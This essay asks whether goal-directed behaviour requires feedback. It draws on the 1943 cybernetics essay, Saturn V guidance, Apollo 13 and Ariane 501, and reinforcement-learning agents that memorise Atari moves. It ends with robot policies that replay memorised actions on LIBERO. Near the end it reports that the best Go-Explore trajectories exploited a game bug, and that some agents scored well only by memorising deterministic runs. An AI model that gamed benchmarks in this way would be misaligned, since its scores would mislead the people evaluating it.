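# Does goal-directed behaviour need ongoing feedback, or can a fixed programme do it?

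## The claim that goals require feedback

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends toward a particular outcome, such as hitting a target, finding a nest or holding a temperature. Two weapons illustrate the main ways of producing it. A target-seeking torpedo steers by signals from its target ship until it strikes. A gunner can aim only before firing, because later information about the target cannot change the shell's path.

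Engineers call the torpedo a closed-loop system because each of its actions depends on measurements it makes during the run. Feedback is information about the results of its own steering that changes what it does next. An open-loop system, such as a musical box, works without new measurements. It runs a fixed programme, a sequence of actions that is set before it starts and that nothing sensed along the way can alter.

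A common claim is that only closed-loop systems can pursue a goal in any serious sense. The usual reason is that the world is full of perturbations, or departures from the expected course, such as a gust of wind, a slipping wheel or a start from slightly the wrong place. A fixed programme takes no account of them, so even a small one should make it fail.

### The argument of 1943

The contrast between the gun and the torpedo comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a seven-page essay by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The essay classifies behaviour only by what goes into an object and what comes out of it, whatever the object is made of. It calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space,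 with some other object or event. The torpedo passes this test, but a clock and a gun do not. A clock's movement is orderly but does not lead to a final condition. People can fire a gun at random as easily as at a target, so reaching a goal is not part of the gun's own performance.

They then distinguished two meanings of "feedback". In the broad engineering sense, some of a machine's output energy returns to it as input, as in certain electrical amplifiers. In the narrower sense, which they adopted, the margin of error between an object and its goal controls the object's behaviour. This feedback is negative because the signals restrict outputs that would otherwise carry the object past the goal. In this sense, they wrote, "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back."

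Their reason was that some signals from the goal must direct the behaviour "at some time". But a snake may strike at a frog, or a frog at a fly, with no signal from the prey once the movement has started. The strike is so fast that nerve impulses would probably not have time to travel from the retina through the central nervous system to the muscles. Rosenblueth and colleagues put such strikes in a separate class, purposeful behaviour without feedback, within a few lines of saying that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback.

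Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on the history of these ideas, attributes the problem to a shift in how "feedback" is used. On his reading, a signal from the goal only starts a purposeful act, whereas in the narrower class that the 1943 essay calls "teleological", feedback adjusts the act continuously. The snake's strike then counts as purposeful, because the snake looks at the frog before it strikes. But this reading considerably weakens the claim that goals require feedback, since a glance before the movement carries no information about its results, and most people who make the claim mean continuous feedback.

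Other examples in the essay are even harder to reconcile with the claim. One is a machine that somebody has set to run into a luminous object although it is insensitive to light. The only signal from the goal went to the person who set the machine up. The essay treats this machine as purposeful but a well-aimed gun as not, and it is hard to see what separates the two. Rosenblueth and colleagues also divided feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive forms, and they classed throwing a stone at a moving target and shooting with a bow and arrow as predictive. The archer may correct the aim until release but cannot correct the arrow's flight afterwards.

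They judged continuous feedback more effective than a strike made without it, particularly when the goal moves, but they also described how feedback can fail. A machine steering by the light of a moving target might overshoot. The error on the far side then produces a stronger correction, which overshoots by more, and the swings widen until the machine misses the target. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. When asked to lift a glass of water to the mouth, such a patient makes larger and larger swings as the glass approaches and spills the water.

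At least one early cyberneticist, W. Ross Ashby, rejected the requirement. The online edition of his journal summarises a series of his notes from 1949 with the line "Goal-seeking behavior does not necessarily imply feedback" (ashby.info, 1949).

### Taylor, Scheffler and Wimsatt

Philosophers soon objected, though mostly to other parts of the essay. It had defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Richard Taylor noted in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that, on this definition, a static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also doubted that anyone can pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. According to Nahas, they widened their classification to count some passive objects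 as purposeful, including a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. This was a large concession, because a needle swings back to north under the pull of the earth's field and has no device for measuring its own error.

Taylor's second difficulty, which Israel Scheffler later developed, is that a system can have a goal that it never reaches or that does not exist. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) describes Scheffler's best-known case, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse comes. If goal-directedness consists in observed patterns of success, there is no success here to observe. One can answer that the cat would have chased a mouse had one appeared, but it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, and the crouching alone does not determine which of these is the goal. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

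The empty mousehole is a problem for the claim that goals require feedback, because a mouse that is not there can send no signals. Tugby, in *Teleology*, describes a repair proposed by Fred Adams, in which the system compares its state with an internal representation of the goal, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything, but for an engineer the repair is natural enough. A thermostat compares the present temperature with a setting, and it can do this even in a room that never reaches the set temperature. The problem of multiple goals arises equally for feedback systems and fixed programmes, since an onlooker may guess the wrong goal for either if it fails.

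Both camps left the concept of feedback almost unexamined in these exchanges and relied on intuition about what it is. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that Taylor, Scheffler and other critics had mainly criticised the 1943 essay's treatment of systems as black boxes and its use of the word "teleological". The broad and narrow senses of feedback are still easy to confuse. Tugby, for example, explains negative feedback by quoting the definition in terms of returning energy, which is the broad sense that the 1943 essay mentioned and then set aside.

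### Persistence and plasticity

Defining goal-directed behaviour without mentioning feedback makes it possible to ask whether feedback is necessary. Gerd Sommerhoff, in a 1950 book on theoretical biology, and the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, from 1961, gave such a definition, which identifies goal-directed systems by their persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if it returns to a course toward its goal after something has pushed it off, and plastic if it reaches the same goal from many starting points. A hunting falcon shows both, since it adjusts its flight when its prey turns and makes for the prey from wherever in the field it is.

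Nagel stated the idea more formally, and Tugby reconstructs his account. Suppose a change in one part of a system would by itself take the system out of its goal state. The system is "directively organised" if its other parts then change so as to keep it in that state or move it back towards it. Some systems can compensate for a wider range of such changes than others, so goal-directedness comes in degrees.

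The torpedo has both marks, plasticity and persistence, but the snake's strike has only plasticity. The snake can aim at a frog in many positions, but it will miss if the frog jumps aside during the strike.

Within limits, a ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push in any direction, and it ends up there from any starting point inside the rim. Taylor's example was a pendulum that settles again at its lowest point after a gust of wind disturbs it. Such cases were a problem for the early theorists, most of whom were unwilling to call them goal-directed and added conditions to exclude them. Nagel, following Sommerhoff, required that the variables involved be independent of one another. His model case was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any speed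 of the engine is compatible with any speed of the arms. The forces on the ball cannot be separated in this way, because the laws of motion fix the displacing force and the restoring force together. Another way to exclude the ball is to require negative feedback, with something like a sensor to detect error.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, count the ball as goal-directed. In their view, persistence and plasticity arise whenever an entity sits inside a larger physical structure that guides it, which they call a field. A sea turtle finds the beach where it hatched by tracking the earth's magnetic field, which still guides it wherever it strays. The mechanisms in the turtle's brain are essential, but they hold no information of their own about the way to the beach. Dung beetles use the Milky Way to roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line,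 and they became disoriented when experimenters fitted them with shields that hid the sky. The guiding structure must be outside the entity it guides but can be inside the organism, as when a chemical gradient in an embryo guides a single cell.

The philosopher Justin Garson had already objected that theories of this type count far too many things as goal-directed. Babcock and McShea accept that rainwater directed into a lake by its bank also qualifies. They even describe swarms of Arctic mosquitoes, which can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou, as a field that steers the herd toward places with fewer insects.

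Babcock and McShea reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that the ball, being extremely simple, has very little of it. They add that the concept of a field is no more permissive than that of a mechanism, which philosophers of science use freely. The appeal to degrees is the better answer, and Nagel had already accepted that directive organisation is graded. But it leaves out a difference that is important for the question of feedback. The shields took away the beetles' guidance even though the Milky Way was still there. No shield could do the same to the ball, because the bowl pushes it directly and the ball senses nothing. Babcock and McShea give a good account of where guidance comes from, but the distinction between closed-loop and open-loop systems depends on a separate question, whether the system measures that guidance or is pushed by it.

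### How errors grow and shrink

Whether a fixed programme fails under small perturbations depends on what happens to an error when nobody corrects it. A simple model makes this exact. Suppose a cart has to follow a straight line across a floor, and let e(t) be its sideways distance from the line, in centimetres, after t steps. Each step changes the distance according to

e(t+1) = a · e(t) + noise.

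At each step, the surroundings multiply any existing error by the factor a, and noise adds an independent random push. The push is equally likely to go left or right and has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1 cm. Because the pushes are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add. If the cart starts on the line, the square of its typical deviation after t steps is therefore 1 + a² + a⁴ + … , with t terms.

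On a flat floor a is 1, so an error neither grows nor shrinks by itself. After 100 steps without correction the sum is 100, and the typical deviation is its square root, 10 cm. The deviation keeps rising, but more and more slowly, and takes 10,000 steps to reach a metre. If the cart measures its error at each step and corrects half of it, a falls to 0.5, the sum settles at 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33, and the deviation stays near 1.15 cm however long the run. If the cart corrects the whole error each time, the deviation is 1 cm, which comes from the push after the last measurement.

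Correcting more strongly than that increases the error. A cart that corrects by twice its error at every step turns each deviation into an equal one on the other side, and after 100 steps it is typically 10 cm off, no better than a cart with no sensor. If it corrects by more than twice the error, its swings grow without limit. Such a cart is the simplest form of the overshooting machine described in the 1943 essay.

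In the next case, the line runs along the bottom of a shallow trough, whose slope removes a tenth of any error at each step, so a is 0.9. The cart doesn't measure or correct anything. The sum settles at 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 and the deviation at about 2.3 cm. If the cart starts a metre off the line, only half a centimetre of that error remains after 50 steps. Engineers call such dynamics open-loop stable, meaning that a small error shrinks by itself while the actions stay fixed. The cart in the trough is persistent and plastic while running a fixed programme.

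A cart on the flat floor that senses its error and corrects a tenth of it per step obeys the same equation as the blind cart in the trough, since correcting a tenth leaves 0.9 of the error. Their paths are statistically identical, so watching from outside, which was the method of the 1943 essay, cannot show which cart has a sensor. An experimenter has to cover the sensor and see whether the cart begins to drift.

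In the last case, the line runs along the top of a ridge, where every error grows by a tenth per step, so a is 1.1. Even without noise, a single initial error of 1 mm doubles about every seven steps and reaches 1 mm × 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13.8 m, after 100 steps. A real cart would have rolled off the ridge long before then. The common claim about fixed programmes is therefore true on the ridge and false in the trough. On the flat floor, its truth depends on how long the run is and how much deviation the task can tolerate.

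Even on the ridge the cart does not need continuous feedback. Suppose the task tolerates an error of 1 cm, ten times the initial 1 mm. The error reaches 9.8 mm after 24 steps and passes the limit on the twenty-fifth. One measurement every 24 steps is therefore enough, provided that the cart can bring the error back to 1 mm each time. A run of 100 steps needs four measurements, and the cart runs open loop between them. In general, the longest safe interval is the logarithm of the tolerated growth divided by the logarithm of a. If the error grows by 50 per cent at each step, the cart needs a measurement every 5 steps. If it grows by 2 per cent, the interval is 116 steps, so a run of 100 steps needs no measurements.

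Noise shortens these intervals. On the ridge, a random push of 0.1 mm per step adds a typical deviation of 2.1 mm over 24 steps, so a cart already close to the limit will often cross it. Looking every 20 steps would restore a reasonable margin.

Few real tasks have the same a from beginning to end. If the blind cart takes 50 steps along the ridge and then 50 in the trough, an initial error of 1 mm grows to 11.7 cm by halfway and then shrinks to 0.6 mm by the end. The cart's success depends on whether the task requires it to stay close to the line throughout or only to finish in the right place. The order also matters, because the error never exceeds 1 mm if the trough comes first.

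### Where feedback can sit

These carts and weapons correct error at different stages. The torpedo and the cart that measures its deviation correct it during execution, by sensing a result of their own action and changing the next action accordingly. This is feedback in the ordinary sense, and it can deal with perturbations that nobody foresaw, as long as the sensor registers them and the system has time and strength to respond. Delay and overcorrection can spoil it, and information theory puts an upper bound on how much control a given amount of measurement can add.

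For the cart in the trough, the mechanics of the body and its surroundings make the correction. Many would refuse to call this feedback, with good reason. The trough has no sensor and no setting to compare a reading with. It also has no signal that someone could interrupt while leaving everything else unchanged, which is the point of Nagel's test with the unhitched governor. Most importantly, the cart's actions stay the same whatever the error, and only the effect of the surroundings on its position changes. Tugby treats it as clear that a pendulum is not a negative feedback mechanism. A physicist may still speak loosely of the slope "feeding back" on the ball, which is harmless as long as nobody then counts every ball in every bowl as evidence that goals require sensing. "Open-loop stability" is a more exact name. It gives a system the persistence that people associate with feedback, but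 only against perturbations that its surroundings happen to undo, so a ball lifted over the rim of the bowl will not return.

Correction can also happen earlier, in the process that produces the programme. A gunner who sees a shell fall short raises the barrel and fires again. Each shell flies open loop, but the series of shots is closed loop because the gunner uses the results of earlier shots to aim later ones. The machine that runs into a lamp without sensing light succeeds because of somebody who could see the lamp. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr spoke of a genetic programme that, as Nahas puts it, natural selection "writes" and "edits" over generations.

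This earlier feedback is easy to overlook because none of it is visible while the programme runs. It reflects only what happened during the trials. The gunner's settings allow for the wind during the ranging shots, but they can't correct for a change in the wind while the tenth shell is in the air.

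## Rockets: a timed script followed by guidance

On every launch, the Saturn V, the three-stage rocket that sent Apollo crews to the moon, flew first open loop and then closed loop. It took about twelve minutes to reach orbit. For slightly more than the first three minutes, its path followed a timed script in which each command depended only on the clock. After that, an onboard computer recalculated the path to orbit every second or two from the rocket's measured position and velocity.

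### The tilt programme

A rocket leaves the pad pointing straight up but has to enter orbit travelling horizontally, so it must turn on the way. The Saturn V's first stage followed a tilt programme, which set the pitch (the angle of the rocket's long axis from the vertical) as a function of time. On the smaller Saturn IB, the pitch command stayed at zero for ten seconds after lift-off and then followed a polynomial in time for about two and a half minutes. If the rocket was too low after 60 seconds, the next command was the same as if it had been on course.

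The first stage followed a script because of the forces from the air. Horn (1965), in *The Iterative Guidance Law for Saturn*, explained that aerodynamic and control loads outweigh other considerations during most of the first stage's flight. A long, thin rocket can withstand far more pressure on its nose than on its side. The sideways load grows with the density of the air, the square of the speed and the angle of attack, which is the angle between the rocket's axis and the oncoming air. To correct an error in position, a guidance system would have to turn the nose away from the airflow, possibly when air pressure on the rocket was greatest. The upper stages can correct the error later, during several minutes of flight where there is hardly any air. Horn added that engineers were still studying whether active guidance could stay within the load limits, so he did not treat the script as the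 only possible method.

Wind also produces an angle of attack. If a wind of 50 metres per second blows across a rocket travelling at 500 metres per second, the air meets the rocket nearly 6 degrees off its axis. Like the gunner, planners corrected for this entirely before the flight, by shaping the tilt programme for the winds they expected at that time of year. If they had allowed for 40 of the 50 metres per second, the remaining angle would be little more than 1 degree.

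The best launch heading changes from minute to minute because the launch site turns with the earth while the moon moves along its orbit. Horn described the heading as a polynomial in the actual time of lift-off, with coefficients that engineers worked out before the flight. A delayed rocket could therefore still set off in the right direction, which is a modest form of plasticity that needed no feedback during the ascent.

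The tilt programme changed in flight only if an engine shut down, in which case a separate rule held the pitch constant for a time to reduce the loads. The computer calculated the rocket's position and velocity throughout, but according to Horn, those calculations served only to give the later, guided phase an up-to-date starting point. The first stage's trajectory was therefore open loop, even though the rocket carried all the sensors needed to correct it.

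It helped that the first stage was predictable. According to NASA's *Saturn V Flight Evaluation Trend Report* (1970), the stage's last engines stopped between 148 and 164 seconds after lift-off on the first eight flights, always within 2.8 seconds of the time predicted for that flight.

### The attitude loop

During the first stage, only the rocket's trajectory was scripted. *Guidance and Control of Saturn Launch Vehicles* (Haeussermann, 1965) treats navigation, guidance and control as separate functions. Navigation works out where the rocket is and how fast it is moving, guidance chooses which way it should point, and control turns it that way. The tilt programme took the place of guidance in the first stage, but control was closed loop from lift-off.

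Gyroscopes measured the rocket's actual attitude (the direction in which it pointed) and its rate of turn. The control system compared the attitude with the command and swivelled the four outer engines through an angle

β = a₀ · (attitude error) + a₁ · (rate of turn).

The first term turns the rocket back towards the commanded attitude, and the second slows the turn so that the rocket does not overshoot. The factors a₀ and a₁ changed at preset times during the flight, so even this feedback loop contained a small timed script.

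The rocket needed this loop because attitude errors can grow by themselves. During part of the ascent, the air pushes on the rocket ahead of its centre of mass, so a slight tilt tends to increase, like the error of the cart on the ridge. No timed sequence of engine movements could have allowed for unforeseen gusts. But engineers also had to limit how strongly the loop reacted, because the gyroscopes detected the rocket bending as well as turning, and moving the engines in response to the bending could have made it worse.

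### Guidance to orbit

Guidance took over about three minutes and twenty seconds after lift-off, when the second stage was already burning. Haeussermann described two "path-adaptive" methods. In the polynomial method, engineers calculate many good trajectories before the flight and fit a formula that gives a suitable pitch for each measured state of the rocket. The iterative method, which the Saturn V used, recalculates the trajectory during the flight.

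In each cycle, the computer compared the rocket's velocity with the velocity it needed in orbit and estimated how long the engines would have to burn to make up the difference. It then chose a pitch, and how fast to change it, to bring the rocket to the right height and direction at the end of the burn. The rocket followed only the first moments of this plan before the computer took new measurements and made another, a process now known as replanning.

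Leaving gravity aside, the estimate of the remaining burn time is

T = (c/a) · (1 − e^(−Δv/c)),

where Δv is the speed still to be gained, c the speed of the exhaust and a the present acceleration. If one of five equally strong engines stops, a falls by a fifth and T therefore rises by a quarter. An accelerometer is enough to produce this correction, even if nothing on board identifies the fault. The Saturn V's computer also had adjustments prepared for engine shutdowns.

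### Apollo 13's early shutdown

The launch of Apollo 13 tested these arrangements in April 1970, more than two days before the flight's oxygen-tank failure. During the second stage's burn, the centre engine of five stopped 132.33 seconds early, according to the *Trend Report*. In *Post Launch Mission Operation Report*, Petrone (1970) gave the preliminary explanation that the stage had begun to shake 14 to 16 times a second, and that the resulting swings in oxygen pressure had tripped a switch that monitored the engine's thrust.

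The shaking came from an unintended feedback loop. Changes in thrust shake the structure, the shaking disturbs the flow of oxygen to the engine, and the disturbed flow changes the thrust again. Petrone reported that the oscillations returned to a normal level once the engine had stopped, with no apparent damage.

The remaining four engines burned 34.53 seconds longer than predicted. Four engines take about 33 seconds to burn the propellant that one engine would have used in 132 seconds, which accounts for nearly all of the extra time. Sensors in the tanks, rather than the guidance calculation, ended this burn. The *Trend Report* puts the liquid oxygen left at about 1,800 pounds, within 4 pounds of the prediction.

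Because the rocket burned the same propellant more slowly, gravity had longer to slow it, and it finished the second stage 223 feet per second (68 metres per second) too slow. The third stage made up for this by burning about 9 seconds longer. When guidance shut that stage down, the rocket's speed was within 1.2 feet per second of the plan. NASA's *Apollo 13 Mission Report* (1970) gives the resulting orbit as 100.2 by 98.0 nautical miles, against a planned circle at 100. The largest error in height was 2 nautical miles, or less than 4 kilometres, after an ascent that took 44 seconds longer than predicted. NASA's flight controllers noted that the early engine shutdown in the second stage had no effect on the rocket's entry into orbit or its departure for the moon.

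A purely timed script would not have reached orbit. If only the third stage had run on a timer, it would have shut down with the rocket about 68 metres per second short of the roughly 7,793 metres per second needed for a circular orbit at 185 kilometres. A craft moving horizontally at that height at 7,725 metres per second is on an ellipse whose lowest point is about 40 kilometres below sea level, so the rocket would have re-entered the atmosphere before completing one orbit. If the second stage had also run on a timer, the four engines would have shut down with more than 30 tonnes of usable propellant left, making the shortfall several times larger.

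Much of the rescue came from two simple stopping rules: the second stage burns until its tanks are nearly empty, and the third burns until the rocket reaches the right speed. With those rules, a rocket following a scripted pitch might still have reached the right speed, but probably at the wrong height and angle, because weaker thrust over a longer time produces a different path. The full guidance calculation corrected the path as well.

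It could do so only because the third stage had propellant to spare. That stage had to burn again to leave orbit for the moon, and the longer first burn used some of its reserve. Petrone put the chance that enough remained at better than "3-sigma", or well over 99 per cent. Apollo 6, an unmanned test in 1968, had a more serious failure when two second-stage engines stopped early. The *Trend Report* shows the second stage burning about 58 seconds longer than predicted and the third about 29 seconds longer. The rocket reached a markedly elliptical orbit instead of the planned circular one.

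### Long stretches without correction

Apollo 13 needed far less feedback once it was coasting to the moon. Flight controllers tracked it and had scheduled several opportunities to correct its course. They skipped the first because the departure burn had been accurate enough. At the second, the crew changed the spacecraft's velocity by about 23 feet per second, as planned, and this was accurate enough for the controllers to skip the third. Between these points the spacecraft coasted, much as the cart on the ridge could run between occasional measurements.

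The empty third stage went further with even less correction. NASA wanted it to strike the moon within 350 kilometres of a seismometer left by the Apollo 12 crew. Six hours into the flight, a 217-second burn set it on course, and tracking data showed that it needed no second burn. Some twelve hours later, gas pressure fell in the platform that held its attitude sensors, and the stage lost attitude control and began to tumble. It still hit the moon almost 60 hours later, about 137 kilometres from the seismometer.

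The result was partly luck. Based on the coordinates in Petrone's report, the stage hit about 65 kilometres from the chosen impact point, while the tracking data had indicated a miss of about 120 kilometres. Shortly after the stage lost attitude control, an unexplained velocity change of 4 to 5 feet per second had moved its course closer to the target. A similar push in another direction could have increased the miss, and nobody could have corrected it.

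Engineers also had a slower feedback loop between missions, like the gunner's between shots. The *Trend Report* collected thrust figures, prediction errors, malfunctions and design changes from all eight flights for them to compare.

### Ariane 501

Faulty feedback led to the loss of the first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, on 4 June 1996. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), describes how the rocket veered off course at a height of about 3,700 metres, some 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, then broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, *Ariane 501* (ESA, 1996), states that the flight was normal for the first 36 seconds, until both inertial reference systems failed. These units supplied the measurements of attitude and motion that the steering depended on.

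The fault was in their software, which tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format too small to hold it (SIAM News, *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error*). Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the number within range. The calculation was for aligning the instruments before launch and had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it was still running.

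According to the technology news site BTW Media, the active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The rocket was flying normally, but the computer swung the nozzles to correct what looked like a large attitude error. At about 39 seconds the angle of attack exceeded 20 degrees, and the resulting loads tore the boosters from the main stage and triggered the self-destruct system. The Saturn V's tilt programme was meant to keep sideways loads of this kind small.

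ESA's *Flight 501 failure*, an early account, says that the boosters and the main stage worked correctly. The steering made the correction that a real error of that size would have required. Feedback helps only as far as the measurement is accurate, because a controller corrects the error it measures, whether or not that error exists. If the cart on the flat floor had a sensor that always read 20 centimetres too far to one side, its corrections would hold it 20 centimetres off the line. With no sensor, it would typically be only 10 centimetres off after 100 steps.

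Ariane 5 could not have solved the problem by flying without feedback. Holding the nozzles still might have done less harm for a few seconds, but attitude errors would soon have grown. Lions and his colleagues recommended instead that a sensor never stop sending its best available estimate. Ariane 5 carried a backup inertial unit, which could have protected the rocket if a component had broken in the first. But both units ran the same software on the same flight, and they failed within 72 milliseconds of each other.

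## An Atari player that memorises its moves

In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets a program play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, usually from the picture on the screen. It became a standard test for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards (here, points) which actions to take. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explained in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in early versions an agent could also score well by memorising moves. The original console had no source of random numbers, and the environment's software started every game from the same internal state, so the same sequence of joystick moves always produced the same game and the same score.

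### Why a script is enough in a deterministic game

In a world like this, the best fixed programme does exactly as well as the best closed-loop policy. A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. Let s₀ be the starting state and f the rule of the game, so that action a in state s leads to state f(s, a). If π is the best closed-loop policy, its run is

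a₀ = π(s₀), s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), a₁ = π(s₁), s₂ = f(s₁, a₁), …

A player can write down a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and play them back without looking at the screen. The first move starts from the same state as before, so it leads to the same s₁. The second move then leads to the same s₂, and so on to the end, so the playback earns the same score as π. No fixed programme can do better, because a closed-loop player can also ignore the screen and play a list of moves, so the best fixed programme and the best closed-loop player earn the same score.

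The proof fails if the game contains even one unpredictable event. Suppose a game shows ten arrows, each pointing left or right at random, and gives a point for each matching button press. A player who looks at the screen scores 10, while any script scores 5 on average.

The proof also assumes that somebody knows f or has already found the right script. Finding a script takes many trial games, and their scores are feedback between runs, like the gunner's ranging shots. The proof doesn't cover what happens after a small error either. A cart that starts exactly on the line and meets no noise will stay on it even along the top of a ridge, where a small error would make it roll off.

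### The Brute

Several of the same researchers had designed an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this determinism. It records in a tree every game it has played. The root is the start of the game, and each branch is a move together with the picture and points that followed, so each node represents one complete history of moves and observations.

After a game ends, the Brute works back from the last node to the root. At each node, it sets the value of the move it made to the points earned plus the value of the best known continuation. Moves it has never tried count as minus infinity, so in a deterministic game each value is a score it has achieved from that node. In the next game it replays the path with the highest value, apart from an occasional random move that may lead to a higher score. If a random move after 200 decisions turns a 30-point game into a 50-point one, the next game repeats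 those 200 decisions and then takes the new branch. Random moves become rarer at nodes the Brute has visited often, which shifts the search towards later parts of the game.

The Brute reads the screen, since the pictures are part of the history that locates it in the tree. But it can use only histories it has seen before. Two histories that differ by a single pixel are separate nodes, and at a new node the Brute picks a move at random. In a deterministic game, the moves already determine the pictures, so reading the screen adds no information and the Brute acts as a script.

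In 2015, Bellemare and colleagues reported that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues used a different scoring protocol, giving it 50 million frames on each of five games and averaging its last 100 scores. Even without noise, it lost on three of the five to DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen. It did worst in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, scoring 1.1 against DQN's 32.2. A fixed script could have scored well, because without noise, replaying the moves from one of DQN's good games would have earned the same score. The Brute failed to find such a script, probably because random moves rarely get the chicken across and it earns nothing until they do.

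### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues added random noise called sticky actions to separate memorised play from robust play. At every time step, with probability 0.25, the environment repeats the agent's previous move instead of making the new one. On average, this delays a new move by a third of a frame, or about six thousandths of a second at the console's usual speed. A player who watches the screen can easily allow for that. For a script, the chance that n changes of move all happen on time is 0.75ⁿ, or 5.6 per cent for ten changes and 0.3 per cent for twenty. A full five-minute game in these tests had 3,600 decisions.

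The researchers then trained the algorithms again with the noise switched on. These were the average scores in 2017:

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

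The Brute kept less than 5 per cent of its score in Asterix and about 10 per cent in Space Invaders. DQN's score rose slightly in two games, but the increases were within the variation between its training runs. A third method, which learned from hand-designed features of the picture, never lost more than a fifth of its score.

The Brute had to learn under the noise as well as play under it, so the table doesn't quite test how a good script copes with disturbance. Almost every game soon took it into a branch it had never seen, so it could not build up a useful memory. Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone came closer to a direct test in 2015, in work that Machado and colleagues reproduce. They compared two versions of an agent, a neural network produced by simulated evolution, across 61 games. One version had memorised its play in the deterministic environment, and the other had trained with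 random disturbances. The memorising agent did significantly worse under several mild kinds of noise. The noise-trained agent held up better, but scored lower when there was no noise.

Some researchers had tried to discourage memorising by starting each game with a random number of idle moves. This changes only the starting state, and the game is deterministic from then on. An agent can therefore memorise a separate script for each possible start, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well. Such an agent has the striking snake's plasticity but no persistence. Sticky actions perturb the game throughout, so they also test persistence.

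Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) made sticky actions the default in *Dopamine*, their research software. The published versions of its four agents had all trained without sticky actions. In Seaquest, a different agent came first under the new defaults, but several other settings had also changed.

### Go-Explore: from a script to a policy

A script can also be a step towards a closed-loop policy. *Go-Explore* (2019) presents a method for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must get past many dangers before earning any points. In its first phase, the method records the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there with random moves. It can return to exactly the same situation if the game is deterministic. The first phase reached a mean score of 57,439 in Montezuma's Revenge, but with fixed trajectories in a game without noise.

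A second phase, which the researchers call robustification, trains a neural network to match the best trajectory when the game is no longer deterministic. *First return, then explore* (2020), which develops the method further, used a version of the "backward algorithm", which starts training near the end of the recorded trajectory. Once the network does at least as well as the recording from there, the starting point moves a little earlier, and this repeats until the network can play the whole game. In many games, the resulting policy scored higher than the trajectory it had learned from, so it had learned more than the list of moves.

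In 51 of the 57 first-phase runs that solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the highest-scoring trajectory exploited a little-known bug in the game. The researchers removed those trajectories before the second phase.

### Robot policies and moved objects

Go-Explore deliberately turns a script into a policy. Many robot policies also learn from recorded movements, but a policy trained this way may learn something close to a script, even if it receives camera images throughout the task.

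Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has four suites of ten tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The policies tested are mostly vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They learn by imitating demonstrations, and many succeed in more than 95 per cent of LIBERO's standard trials.

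A fixed programme can complete much of the LIBERO benchmark. While preparing training data, *La-JEPA* (2026) replayed the recorded actions of 2,000 LIBERO demonstrations, each from its own recorded starting state, and 1,777 of them completed the task. The standard test starts differ from the training starts only by amounts that are hard to see. A policy also has little time to recover from a mistake. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reports that the step limits in one widely used version of the test are just above the length of the longest demonstration, leaving as few as 15 spare steps in the suite of long tasks. A high score on LIBERO is therefore weak evidence that a policy can correct itself.

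Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, changed the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA, an open-source model, and π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. All three had scored above 90 per cent on the original tasks. With the objects in different positions, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, while π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time on one suite. In a separate test of how far the target could move, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units and π0.5 beyond about 0.4.

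Individual trials looked even more like a replayed recording. When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised action sequences and layouts.

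In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models and variants under seven kinds of change. π0's success rate fell from 94.2 to 15.8 per cent when the camera was in a new position, and to 6.6 per cent when the arm started in a new pose. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1 to 59.7 and 37.2 per cent in the same two tests, but a new background lowered its success rate by less than 5 points. Several models did well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target itself was moved.

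### Feedback on the way to a remembered place

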